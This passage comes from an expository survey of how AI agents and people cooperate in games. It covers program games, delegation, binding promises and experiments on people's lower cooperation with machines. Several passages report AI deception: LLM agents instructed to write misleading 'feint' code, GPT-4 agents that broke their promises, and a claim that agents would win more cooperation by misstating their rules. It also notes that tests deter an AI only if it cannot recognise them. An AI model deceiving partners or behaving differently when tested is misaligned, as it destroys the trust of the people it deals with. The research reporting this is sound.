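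Neither DupocBot nor CupodBot can prove anything about a person. DupocBot therefore defects, even against someone who would have cooperated no matter what, and that person gets 0. CupodBot cooperates, so anyone who has read its code can defect and get 5.

When an agent can't read its partner's code, the obvious fallback is tit for tat. An agent playing tit for tat treats people well in a long game, but it can't respond to a defection if the game has only one round. So an agent that reads code when it can and reciprocates when it can't has no advantage over plain tit for tat when its partner is a person.

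Duclaux and colleagues proved a general result that covers this case. Suppose one player can always change their move without changing anything the other player's program reads. Then in any equilibrium where nobody randomises, that player's move is a best response to what the other player actually does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means defecting, and the other player then does best to defect too.

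In the last row of the table, changing the order of moves avoids this result. If the person moves first and the agent sees the move, the agent doesn't need to know the person's intentions. The person gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The person's ability to read the agent's code now matters too, because otherwise they would have no reason to believe that the agent will return their cooperation instead of taking 5. The reverse order doesn't work, since a selfish person who moves second will defect on an agent that has already cooperated. And in many dilemmas, neither side can wait for the other or see the other's move in time.

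### When an agent knows something about its partner

Duclaux and colleagues also studied partial transparency, where a program gets only some information about its partner's code. Each program receives a belief (a set of probabilities for the programs its partner might be) instead of the code itself.

For example, a program might receive a belief that its partner is DupocBot with probability 0.85 and DefectBot with probability 0.15. It works out what it would do against each, and cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, a fixed number that measures its caution. Here it would cooperate only with DupocBot, so it cooperates if α is 0.8 and defects if α is 0.9. Unlike the original DupocBot, this version can lose to a defector, because it may cooperate when its partner is actually DefectBot.

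The researchers took the eight programs from their earlier experiment and varied how much a belief revealed about the partner's identity. They measured this transparency as the share of uncertainty the belief removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). One kind of belief left uncertainty between programs that behave alike, and the other left it between programs with similar code.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which higher-scoring programs spread reached it. At each level of caution, populations reached a cooperative equilibrium as soon as transparency was high enough for one to exist.

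More cautious programs needed more transparency to cooperate. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for beliefs based on behaviour and 0.07 for beliefs based on code. With caution at 1, cooperation required full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling. These sharp thresholds depend partly on an assumption about pairings whose outcome nobody has proved. Under the opposite assumption, populations still reached full cooperation at high transparency, but not through a single threshold.

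These figures describe eight short programs that learn equally much about each other, so they don't show how well an agent must know a person. An agent could judge a person by their record, such as cooperating in nine of their last ten deals. But the person can defect today without changing that record, which is the situation in the theorem about unseen changes. Duclaux and colleagues similarly argue that tests deter bad behaviour in an AI model only if it can't tell the test inputs from real ones. A person can usually tell which deal is most worth cheating on, so a good record gives them a reason to cooperate only if they expect to need it again. This is ordinary reputation in a repeated game.

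### Agents defined by numbers

A neural network is a long list of numbers, and a small change to them usually changes its behaviour only slightly. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) adapts the program game to agents of this kind.

In their simplest model, each player chooses a single number, θ₁ or θ₂. The first player cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂) and the second with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. When γ is 0, neither player reads the other.

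Suppose both numbers start at 0, so each player cooperates half the time, and each player adjusts its own number in small steps to raise its own payoff. If the first player raises θ₁ slightly, its own cooperation goes up, and its partner's goes up by γ times as much. At the starting point, each unit increase in the first player's cooperation lowers its payoff by 1.5, while each unit increase in its partner's cooperation raises it by 3.5. Raising θ₁ therefore increases the first player's payoff when 3.5γ is more than 1.5, or when γ is above 3/7 (about 0.43).

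Todorov and colleagues proved a general formula for this threshold, and their simulations of four games matched it closely. These players are as selfish as the naive learners that ended up defecting, but they learn to cooperate because neither can change its own behaviour without shifting its partner's in the same direction. Similar agents are in the same position, and at a similarity of b = 3/7 they also cooperate half the time in the similarity equilibrium.

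If one player in the model is a person, the agent can't read them, so the coupling on the agent's side is 0. Each extra unit of cooperation lowers the person's payoff by 1.5, and the agent doesn't cooperate more in return, so a person who learns from their payoffs will cooperate less and less. The agent, which the person can read, would gain by cooperating if the person responded strongly enough to its number, but the person has no selfish reason to respond that way.

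Machines may not find the cooperative outcome either. When Todorov and colleagues let neural networks learn the coupling as well, those that started with a strong coupling reached high payoffs, but those that started with none often failed to discover it. The model also assumes that each player has full access to the other's numbers, and a company with a closed model would be unlikely to grant that access.

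### Handing the move to a readable agent

A person can become readable by letting a program play for them. If two people both submit DupocBot, for example, each gets a payoff of 3 in a single round.

The program must control the move, as with the charitable funds' donations. Conitzer's slides open with a conversation in which one self-driving car asks another whether its occupant would take back control and pull over if tailgated. If the occupant can take the wheel, a partner that has read the car's code still doesn't know what the car will do. The partner has to verify both what the code does and that nobody can override it. The second check is easier for a payment that an independent party already holds than for a car with a steering wheel.

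Language models can do some of the reading. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84.2 per cent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Strategies that randomise were harder for the models to judge. Models newer than these, which date from 2025, would probably do better.

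An agent that copies the move it predicts from the other player makes cooperation the better choice for that player once its predictions are right more than about 71 per cent of the time. The accuracy in this test would therefore be enough if it were the same for cooperative and uncooperative programs. Unlike a person playing for themselves, a designer can't switch to defection without changing the program the agent reads. But the strategies in the test came from a public library and weren't written to fool a language model.

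Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested agents that could write misleading code. Agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten-round games and revised them nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous program. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the deceptive agents often wrote feints, meaning code designed mainly to mislead, and they still did not earn much more than their opponents. In simulated populations playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, either the honest or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix.

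The agents relied on reading code most in the first version of their programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they soon dropped it in favour of simple strategies like tit for tat, which work well over ten rounds. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about single-round games, where an agent can't fall back on reciprocity.

Delegation also depends on what people tell their agents to do. *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making*, an article from the researchers' own institute, USC ICT, describes experiments by de Melo and colleagues with 1,225 participants. People who programmed an autonomous vehicle in advance cooperated more than those who drove themselves. The researchers had expected the opposite, because earlier work suggested that people become more selfish when they act through human intermediaries. They think people focus less on the immediate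 selfish reward when they program in advance. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also reports more cooperation when people programmed a vehicle in advance.

Deciding moves in advance may be enough to make people fairer, even without a machine. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) cites another study by de Melo, in which people became fairer when they acted through a machine. The result was the same when participants stated their move for every possible situation before the game began, with no mention of programming.

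Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran their own experiment with groups of six. Each player started with 40 units and could pay 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120, the players kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing everything.

| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 |
| Agents that people chose from a set of five | 13 of 15 |
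| Agents that people customised | 7 of 8 |
| People together with agents from earlier successful groups | 11 of 16 |

Groups of delegates did best, but with so few groups the difference could easily be due to chance. Mixed groups did about as well as groups of people, which suggests that any benefit of delegation may depend on everyone delegating. Payoffs were also more unequal with delegates. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, warns that such inequality may discourage people from delegating. It also describes a simulated population where people could delegate or play for themselves. Choosing a ready-made agent worked best there in the long run.

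People don't always give their agents cooperative instructions. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite negotiation and trading studies in which participants designed agents that were more selfish than people tend to be in person. Their own experiment shows that many people will write cooperative rules for an agent. But the agents in it responded to earlier contributions and did not read each other's code, so it doesn't test whether people would trust agents that do.

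Few people could check a program themselves, so most who delegate would have to rely on a language model or a trusted certifier to know that their agent does what they want and can judge the partner's code. A partner who hasn't delegated may also want to know whom the agent represents. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) report an online experiment with 1,198 participants, who reciprocated more with a machine when they knew that a person would receive its payoff.

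### Promises that bind both sides

People who make their own moves can still promise to cooperate. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites older experiments in which group discussion sharply reduced defection, largely because people promised to cooperate and kept their word even though nothing forced them to.

Suppose an agent's code makes it cooperate with anyone who promises to cooperate, and a fraction h of those people keep their promise. The agent averages 3h with them. If it defected on everyone, people who had read its code would defect too, and it would get 1. So the agent does better by accepting promises if more than a third of people keep them. But anyone who breaks a promise gets 5, so the agent is easy to exploit, and h could fall as people find this out.

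A binding conditional promise avoids the problem. Each player chooses whether to sign the statement "I will cooperate if you sign this too". If both sign, both must cooperate, and each gets 3. If only one signs, the promise has no effect, and both defect for 1 each. Signing never leaves a player worse off than refusing, and it gains them 2 if the other player signs. Like DupocBot, the signer cooperates only if the partner meets a condition, but this condition is a signature, which a person can provide.

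*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) analyses promises of this kind, in which each player rules out certain actions if the other makes a matching commitment. Other people can check whether a player kept the promise by looking at what the player did, without access to code or intentions.

A check after the game deters cheating only if there is a penalty. With the payoffs used here, a player who breaks the promise while the other keeps it gains 2, so making cheats forfeit a deposit of more than 2 would be enough to deter them. The agent has to verify that the person has paid the deposit, the person has to verify that the agent's owner has paid one too, and both have to trust whoever judges the outcome. People can do this, since it is much like checking an ordinary contract. The method fails when nobody can observe the moves afterwards.

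The customised agents in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues give some idea of which conditional commitments people would make. Participants set a rule before the game and could not change it during play. Of the 48 rules, about 41 per cent made the agent contribute when the others had contributed too little, and 31 per cent contributed 2 units every round, a fair share of the target. Only about 10 per cent were reciprocal, the closest to "I will if you will", and 8 per cent contributed nothing.

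Making up for other people's shortfall is sensible in that game because it can save everyone's money. A player who followed the same rule in a Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate with a defector and get 0. So the experiment shows that people will commit to conditional rules in advance, but not that they would choose reciprocal rules in a game where they need them.

### Binding oneself in steps

Players can also gradually give up their ability to defect, so that neither takes a large risk by going first. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) studies players who take turns giving up options and can each stop if the other does.

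Giving up defection all at once doesn't work in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, because the partner can then defect and take everything. It can work if the players have another way to punish. Deng and Conitzer give an example with a third, "painful" move that leaves both players with little. If one player gives up defection and the partner still defects, the first player would respond with the painful move, and each would get 0.5. The partner is therefore better off giving up defection too, after which both cooperate and each gets 3.

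Without such a move, players can limit how likely they are to defect. Suppose the first player commits to cooperating with a probability of at least 40 per cent, and the second refuses to do the same. The second player then gets at most 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, which is less than the 3 that both approach if they keep making such commitments.

This calculation covers only the first refusal. If the second player stops when her remaining probability of defecting is a and the first player's is b, her expected payoff is 3 + 2a − 3b − ab. With steps of 40 per cent, b is always 0.6a when her turn comes. Refusing her first step gives her 2.6, but refusing her fourth gives about 3.015, slightly more than she would get by going on. The arrangement therefore breaks down after a few steps, and a partner who foresees this has less reason to begin.

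The solution is to take smaller steps. With these payoffs, a player never gains by stopping if each step removes at most a third of a player's remaining probability of defecting, so the 30 per cent steps described earlier are safe. Conitzer's slides use 40 per cent steps in a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, where the temptation to defect is weaker and the larger steps work throughout.

The players also must not know which step is the last. Whoever takes the last step gives something up and gets nothing in return, so a selfish player would refuse it. The partner would then refuse the step before, and so on back to the start. Deng and Conitzer avoid this by deciding at random after each step whether the process ends. When the chance of ending is small, another folk theorem holds, so the players can come as close as they like to full cooperation, but also to lopsided outcomes. A fixed number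 of steps can also nearly work, meaning that nobody gains more than a small amount by stopping early.

A person can read each commitment that an agent adds to its code. A person's promise to cooperate with 40 per cent probability is harder to check, because no one can tell from a single move whether they kept it. Deng and Conitzer suggest tying the promise to an outside event such as the weather. If a person cannot make a particular move on cloudy days, and 30 per cent of days are cloudy, they can make it at most 70 per cent of the time. *Disarmament Games With Resource*, also by Deng and Conitzer, models another option, in which players give up resources, or fractions of them, instead of probabilities.

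The two charitable funds from the program game show how a person could take part. Suppose an AI system runs one fund and a person runs the other, each with $10,000. The AI system sends $3,000 to the climate project, and nobody can reverse the payment. If the person now gives all her money locally, her fund gets 30,000 units, plus 6,000 from the AI system's donation, for a total of 36,000. It would get 40,000 if both funds gave everything to the climate project, so she has a reason to send $3,000 too. They can continue in turns, each sending 30 per cent of what they have left. If she had refused, the AI system's fund would have lost only 3,000 units by going first.

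Neither side has to read the other's code or predict the other's choice, and a person can check a bank transfer as well as a program can. But the method works only if the players can divide the stake and the payments are visible and final. It would not help two drivers who reach a junction at the same moment, because they have nothing to divide and no time to take turns.

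## How people treat machine partners

When the AI system in the charity example sends the first $3,000, the payoffs give the person running the other fund a reason to match it. People also often return a favour because they feel they should, but they may feel this less strongly towards a machine.

In some experiments, people cooperate less with machines than with other people, a tendency called the machine penalty. Machines may be worse partners, or people may respond differently to the same behaviour when they believe it comes from a machine. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment has to vary the partner's behaviour separately from its label, meaning how the researchers describe the partner to participants.

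### Hidden and disclosed machines

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms for playing repeated games. S++ performed best overall. It chooses among a set of ready-made strategies and looks for a better one when it earns less than expected from earlier rounds. Copies of S++ learned to cooperate with each other. But when S++ played four different games with people, the two players reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate reliably either.

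The researchers then built S#, a version of S++ that can exchange messages with its partner. Before each round, S# picks messages from a fixed list to describe the strategy it is following, and it considers its partner's proposals when choosing a strategy. In the final study, 66 volunteers played three games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, on a screen that hid whether their partner was a person or S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. S# did about as well with people as people did with each other.

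Pairs of S# did better still. Once cooperation was under way, S# rarely broke it off, and it usually did what it had proposed. Many people did break it off, which almost always left them worse off, and a sizeable share broke some of their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimated that people who matched S# in both respects would have cooperated with each other nearly as often as two copies of S# did.

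This study could not show how people treat a machine they recognise, because the screen hid the partner's identity. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 698 online participants played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. About half played with another person and half with S++. The researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite.

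Averaged over both labels, people cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with S++ and 41 per cent with another person. Disclosing that S++ was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated its advantage. The label had no clear effect in the first round. In the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with partners labelled as bots, whatever those partners had done so far, and the gap lasted for the rest of the game.

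The researchers told another 190 people, before they played a disclosed bot, that people do better if they treat the bot as a human. The advice made no difference.

In a long game, telling people that they are playing a bot can also change how the bot behaves. S++ started with an expected payoff of 3 per round, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and lowered it as people defected. This expected payoff fell further when people knew they were playing a bot. S++ tries less to reach mutual cooperation when its expected payoff is lower, so people's prejudice against bots reduced its efforts to cooperate.

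Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues asked whether people might accept machines that hide that they are machines, much as orchestras hold auditions behind a screen so that juries judge only the playing. Both sides could benefit, since people who cooperated more with bots also earned more. But a machine cannot ask someone for permission to pass as a person without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to agree on a general policy in advance. The case for such a policy depends on whether disclosure always reduces cooperation, and later experiments suggest that it does not.

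### Exploitation without distrust

People might defect on a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to take advantage. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations in *Algorithm exploitation*, using games that people played only once. In the main experiments, they told participants that the AI was being developed to reason like people. Its choices copied those that people had made in the same game, so partners labelled as human and as AI behaved the same way.

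The table shows how many people cooperated. In the Trust game, the first player can cooperate or end the game with 30 points each. If the first player cooperates, the second can also cooperate, which gives them 70 each, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

| Game | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, moving first | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, replying to cooperation | 75% | 34% |
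| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

Distrust does not explain these gaps. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 59 per cent of participants expected a person to cooperate and 52 per cent expected the AI to, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who expected cooperation, 71 per cent cooperated with a person but only 54 per cent with the AI. People also reported feeling guilty about exploiting a person but not an AI.

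A wish to beat the machine does not explain the gaps either. In Stag Hunt, a player who hunts hare while the partner hunts stag earns more than the partner, but less than if both had hunted stag. Few people did this to the AI, and the small gap in that game could also be due to chance. Clear gaps appeared only in games where players could earn more by exploiting their partner.

The Trust game matters most for designers because the order of moves made a large difference. Only 34 per cent of participants returned an AI's cooperation, compared with 75 per cent for a person. An agent that moved first with these participants would average about 24 points (34 per cent of 70), less than the 30 it could get by ending the game at once. It would need about 43 per cent of people to return its cooperation to break even. But people were as willing to move first with an AI as with a person, so an agent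 that waits for the person's move and then copies it avoids the situation in which people treat machines worst. If the agent has to move first, it is safer to divide the stake into small steps, as in the charity example.

### A human-like algorithm and a payoff-maximising one

If people cooperate less with machines, making a machine play like a person might help. In the closest direct test, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024, *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*) recruited 1,847 people online, assigned each to one of three kinds of partner, and described the partner truthfully.

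- The human partner was another participant.
- The "imitator" copied human play. For each game, it picked one person from the human groups at random and drew its moves from what that person had done in similar situations.
- The "optimizer" was a reinforcement learning algorithm that had trained against the imitator to earn as much as possible. It based each move on the moves in the first round and in the latest one.

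Participants played ten repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, each with a new partner. In each round, both players earned 90 if they both cooperated and 40 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 120 and the partner earned nothing. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 0.4, 0.55 or 0.85, depending on the group.

The chance of another round works like a discount factor. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium when that chance is at least 0.375. But a player who cooperates risks meeting a defector, so the researchers also used a stricter threshold, the chance at which grim trigger does as well as permanent defection against a partner equally likely to be using either.

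With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger earns 3/(1−γ) against itself and γ/(1−γ) against a permanent defector. Permanent defection earns 5 + γ/(1−γ) against grim trigger and 1/(1−γ) against itself. Grim trigger has the higher total when γ is above 0.6, although cooperation can be an equilibrium at 0.5. In the experiment, the threshold for a higher total was 7/12, or about 0.58, and only the longest games were above it.

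The next table shows how often people opened a game with cooperation, leaving out the first three games as practice.

| Chance of another round | Human partner | Imitator | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% |

The first two columns differ by 11 to 23 percentage points. The imitator played much as people did, so this machine penalty is almost entirely an effect of the label.

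The optimizer never opened with cooperation in the two shorter games and always did so in the longest. In the shorter games, people cooperated with it less than with the imitator. The two algorithms also had different descriptions, which could have contributed to this gap, but experience of the optimizer's defections probably mattered more. More than half of participants opened their first game with cooperation whichever partner they had, and cooperation with the optimizer then fell sharply in the second game.

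In the longest games, the optimizer, an algorithm trained to maximise its payoff, opened with cooperation more often than any person did, yet people opened with cooperation less often against it than against each other. They averaged 87 points per round against it, while it averaged 56. The imitator, which merely copied people, did better, earning 63 from them in the same games.

The likely reason is that the optimizer trained on how people treat other people. Real participants knew they were playing an algorithm and treated it worse than its training partners had. An agent trained on records of games between people could have the same problem.

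The optimizer does badly on the tests of trust set out earlier. People could exploit it in the longest games, and in the shorter ones they averaged about 37 points, less than the 40 that constant mutual defection would have given them. In the researchers' simulations, two optimizers cooperated almost exactly when the stricter threshold predicts, so they would have done well together in the long games.

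The penalty may have been larger because participants could reasonably think that exploiting an algorithm hurt no one. Nobody received the algorithms' earnings, and the instructions did not mention what happened to them. The penalty might be smaller for an agent that spends a real owner's money, since von Schenk and colleagues found that people reciprocate more when a person receives the machine's payoff.

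### Language models that are fair, kind or selfish

Unlike the algorithms in the last two experiments, language models can explain their choices. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 agents with 1,152 students in China. Each student played ten single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, each with a new partner, and both players sent two messages before choosing. Each player got 70 if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the partner got 10.

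A short passage in each agent's instructions gave it one of three personas. The cooperative agent cared about both players' payoffs, while the selfish agent cared only about its own. The fair agent sought a high payoff for itself and cared about fairness too, but put its own interests somewhat ahead of its partner's. In half of the sessions, the researchers told students whether their partners were people or "intelligent machines". In the other half, they said only that partners could be either.

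When students knew what kind of partner they had, they cooperated with fair agents about as much as with people. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. They cooperated much less with cooperative agents (0.52 standard deviations below the rate with people) and even less with selfish ones (0.97 below). The pattern was the same when they did not know what kind of partner they had.

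People treated cooperative agents worse than fair agents, even though cooperative agents always kept their word. Students never met the same partner twice, but they met ten partners of the same kind and could learn what that kind would tolerate. The researchers paid students for correctly guessing how often other participants cooperated. Among those who had met cooperative agents, some expected others to return the kindness and some expected them to exploit it. Those who had met fair agents gave higher estimates than any other group, including the group that played with people.

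Fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected. Across all three personas, people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises in this way. Wang and colleagues see these broken promises as part of strong reciprocity, which means being ready to cooperate but also ready to stop when the other side does not. Reviewers who read the agents' reasoning found that fair agents broke promises mainly to avoid being exploited or ending up with less than their partner.

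This does not show that breaking promises makes people more cooperative, because the researchers chose the personas but not how often each agent broke its word, and the personas differ in other ways. Fair agents also reached more agreements to cooperate than any other kind of partner, including people. A better test would compare a fair agent that breaks promises with one that refuses to promise when it distrusts its partner. If both did equally well, a designer would have no reason to prefer the one that breaks promises.

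### What one conversation changes

Students in the GPT-4 experiment could always talk to their partner, so the experiment does not show how much talking helped. *Playing Against the Machine* measured this with 234 participants, most of whom played with the newer model GPT-5.2. The game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an 80 per cent chance of another round. Each player got 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got nothing. Each participant played seven of these repeated games and knew whether the partner was an AI or a person.

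| Partner and conversation | How often participants cooperated |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% |
| Person, chat before every round | 76% |

A single conversation accounted for nearly all of the increase in cooperation. The AI almost always opened by cooperating, with or without chat, so the conversation changed how people played and not the AI's opening move. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64 per cent of games, and the person defected first in nearly all of those games.

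The researchers then estimated which strategies best matched people's moves. When people could chat before every round, the most common strategy with a human partner was tit for tat, at 40 per cent. Unconditional cooperation was the most common with the AI, also at 40 per cent, but accounted for 15 per cent with a human partner. So people seem to reciprocate with each other but cooperate with the AI whatever it does.

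This finding is weaker than it sounds. Someone who plays tit for tat with a partner that never defects makes the same moves as someone who would cooperate regardless. The two behave differently only in rounds that follow a defection, and these made up 16 per cent of rounds with the AI when people could chat before every round. The difference in unconditional cooperation also fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

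Self-interest would be enough to explain steady cooperation with this AI. Its moves mostly matched tit for tat, and when no chat was possible it often kept punishing a defection until the game ended. If it punished forever, a player who always cooperated would earn an expected 30/0.2 = 150 points, while one who defected from the start would earn 37 + 0.8 × 17/0.2 = 105. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma that Karpus and colleagues used, by contrast, a player facing a cooperative AI always did better by defecting. People can cooperate with a machine in a long game without feeling any obligation to it, as long as they understand how it will respond.

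Speakers in the experiment also kept their promises of conditional cooperation at least 94 per cent of the time when the partner had cooperated, but carried out only half of their threats to punish. These figures combine statements by people and by the AI. Before the first round, people made fewer than one in five of the statements that set out a rule, so the results reflect the AI's consistency at least as much as people's.

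The participants who chatted with the AI were at Lancaster, while those who played it without chat or played another person were at Birmingham. The two student populations are similar, and a change of laboratory is unlikely to explain a 35-point rise. The change could more easily affect the gap between the AI and a human partner, which was 8.4 points before rounding and shrank to three points by the last three games.

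### Groups where only the total is visible

In all the experiments so far, people could see what their one partner did. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) studied a public goods game with groups of three people and one bot. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Each contributed token returned only 0.375 tokens to its contributor but 1.5 to the group.

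The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average. The researchers described it to the group as either a person or an AI, which made six conditions. Players saw only the group's total contribution.

Among the 236 participants, average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two labels. A formal test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. People gave more when the group had given more in the previous round, equally so under both labels. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma afterwards, the label again made no clear difference. About 19 per cent of participants doubted what the researchers had told them about the group, but excluding these participants did not change the conclusion.

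The bot's strategy made little difference either. Mutzner and colleagues think this is because the bot's contribution was combined with two people's, so nobody could tell what the bot had done. The statistical model probably understates the bot's influence, because it already accounts for the group's previous contributions, and a generous or selfish bot would affect the others through those. But the plain averages also largely overlapped.

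The result applies to groups where people are the majority and individual choices are hidden. The researchers contrast it with an experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which participants believed that all their partners were machines. The machine penalty appeared in that experiment and disappeared only when players could both reward and punish each other.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. The table sets out what each experiment held constant.

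| Experiment | Same behaviour under both labels? | Could players talk? | Cooperation with the machine, compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Same algorithm, which then adapted | No | About 10 points lower |
| Karpus and colleagues, Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No | 13 points lower |
| Blonski and colleagues, imitator | Yes, closely | No | 11 to 23 points lower |
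| Wang and colleagues, fair agents | No | Yes | About the same |
| *Playing Against the Machine* | No | Yes | The same or slightly higher |
| Mutzner and colleagues | Yes | No | The same, with only group totals visible |

Whenever the machine behaved like a person and its partner could see its moves, people cooperated less with it than with a person. The two experiments with language models found no such penalty, but their machines could talk and did not behave like people. These experiments show that a machine can make up for the penalty by being a good partner, but not that people had stopped applying it.

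Students reached more agreements with fair GPT-4 agents than with people, but they generally broke their promises to agents more often. The extra agreements may therefore have hidden a weaker sense of obligation. The GPT-5.2 experiment had no pairs of people playing without chat, so nobody knows whether chat removed a penalty against agents or there was none to begin with.

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that responding to a partner's actions and feeling obliged to reciprocate are separate parts of cooperation. This fits the evidence well. People respond to a machine's behaviour, as the collapse of cooperation with the selfish agents and the optimizer shows. But they seem to feel less obliged to reciprocate with a machine than with a person, and this matters most when they can gain by defecting without later consequences. When people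 know how a machine will respond in later rounds, self-interest can motivate them to cooperate instead.

Both language models reached human levels of cooperation after the researchers told participants that the models were machines, so hiding a machine's identity is not the only way to get people to cooperate with it.

### When people cannot interpret the strategy

An agent may have a good reason to cooperate that its partner cannot see. It may have found a proof, recognised a near-copy of itself, or learned a rule that its developers cannot describe. A person sees only the agent's moves, and a cooperative move could come from reciprocity, unconditional kindness, or an attempt to build trust before a betrayal, each of which calls for a different response.

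The experiments suggest that people who cannot tell what kind of partner they have cooperate less than is good for them. In games without chat, GPT-5.2 almost always opened with cooperation, yet people cooperated only about half the time. Participants who played the optimizer needed several games to adjust to it. In the long extortion experiments, even people who knew they faced a program took hundreds of rounds to become more cooperative.

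Comparing S++ with S# gives the best evidence that explanation helps, because S# uses the same underlying strategy and adds only messages. Copies of S++ cooperated without messages as often as people did with messages, so it was mainly people who needed the explanation. But pairs of people gained just as much from messages as people paired with S#, so without messages, people may find each other as hard to understand as they find a machine. Since that study hid the partner's identity, nobody has yet tested how much explanation helps when people know that the partner using this strategy is a machine.

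The explanation probably has to be specific. General advice to treat a bot like a person had no effect, whereas cooperation rose substantially when people talked with GPT-5.2, which nearly always stated a rule such as returning cooperation and punishing defection. The games differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, people can play with an agent whose strategy is complicated without following its reasoning, as long as they know what will happen if they cooperate and what will happen if they don't.

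Many of the agents described earlier would not win much cooperation by answering honestly. DupocBot would have to tell a person that it will defect whatever they do, because it cannot prove anything about them. A shaper like SHAPER would have to admit that it cooperates only until its partner has stopped learning. These agents would do better with people if they hid or misstated their rules.

Fluent talk makes that easier. The selfish GPT-4 agents reached agreements to cooperate about as often as people did, but often broke them. Students learned to distrust these agents because they met ten in a row, but someone who meets such an agent only once has no past behavior to judge it by. In that case, a stated rule is worth relying on only if the person can check it, for instance through a deposit that the agent's owner loses if the agent breaks the rule.

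## Agents that coordinate with copies of themselves but not with people

An agent that is willing to cooperate can still fail if its partner approaches the task differently. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, it doesn't matter which side they take as long as their choices match. Such a choice is a convention, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate. People learn conventions from each other, but AI agents often develop theirs through self-play, training against copies of themselves, and outsiders have no way of knowing which conventions they have settled on.

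### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. They score 1 point if they both pull the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. The first nine levers have no labels or positions that would tell them apart.

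Suppose an agent learns this game through self-play. As soon as the two copies happen to favour one of the nine levers, each does better by pulling it more often, and training ends with a perfect score of 1. Which lever they settle on depends on chance. A second agent trained separately in the same way has a one-in-nine chance of settling on the same one, so the two agents average only 0.11 together.

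With a stranger, the sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both players can single out. If the stranger pulls it with probability s and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, pulling it earns 0.9s on average and pulling any other lever earns (1 − s)/9, so the 0.9 lever is better when s is above about 11 per cent. Two players who reason this way get 0.9 every time. Self-play would never lead an agent to this lever, because a pair of copies can always do better.

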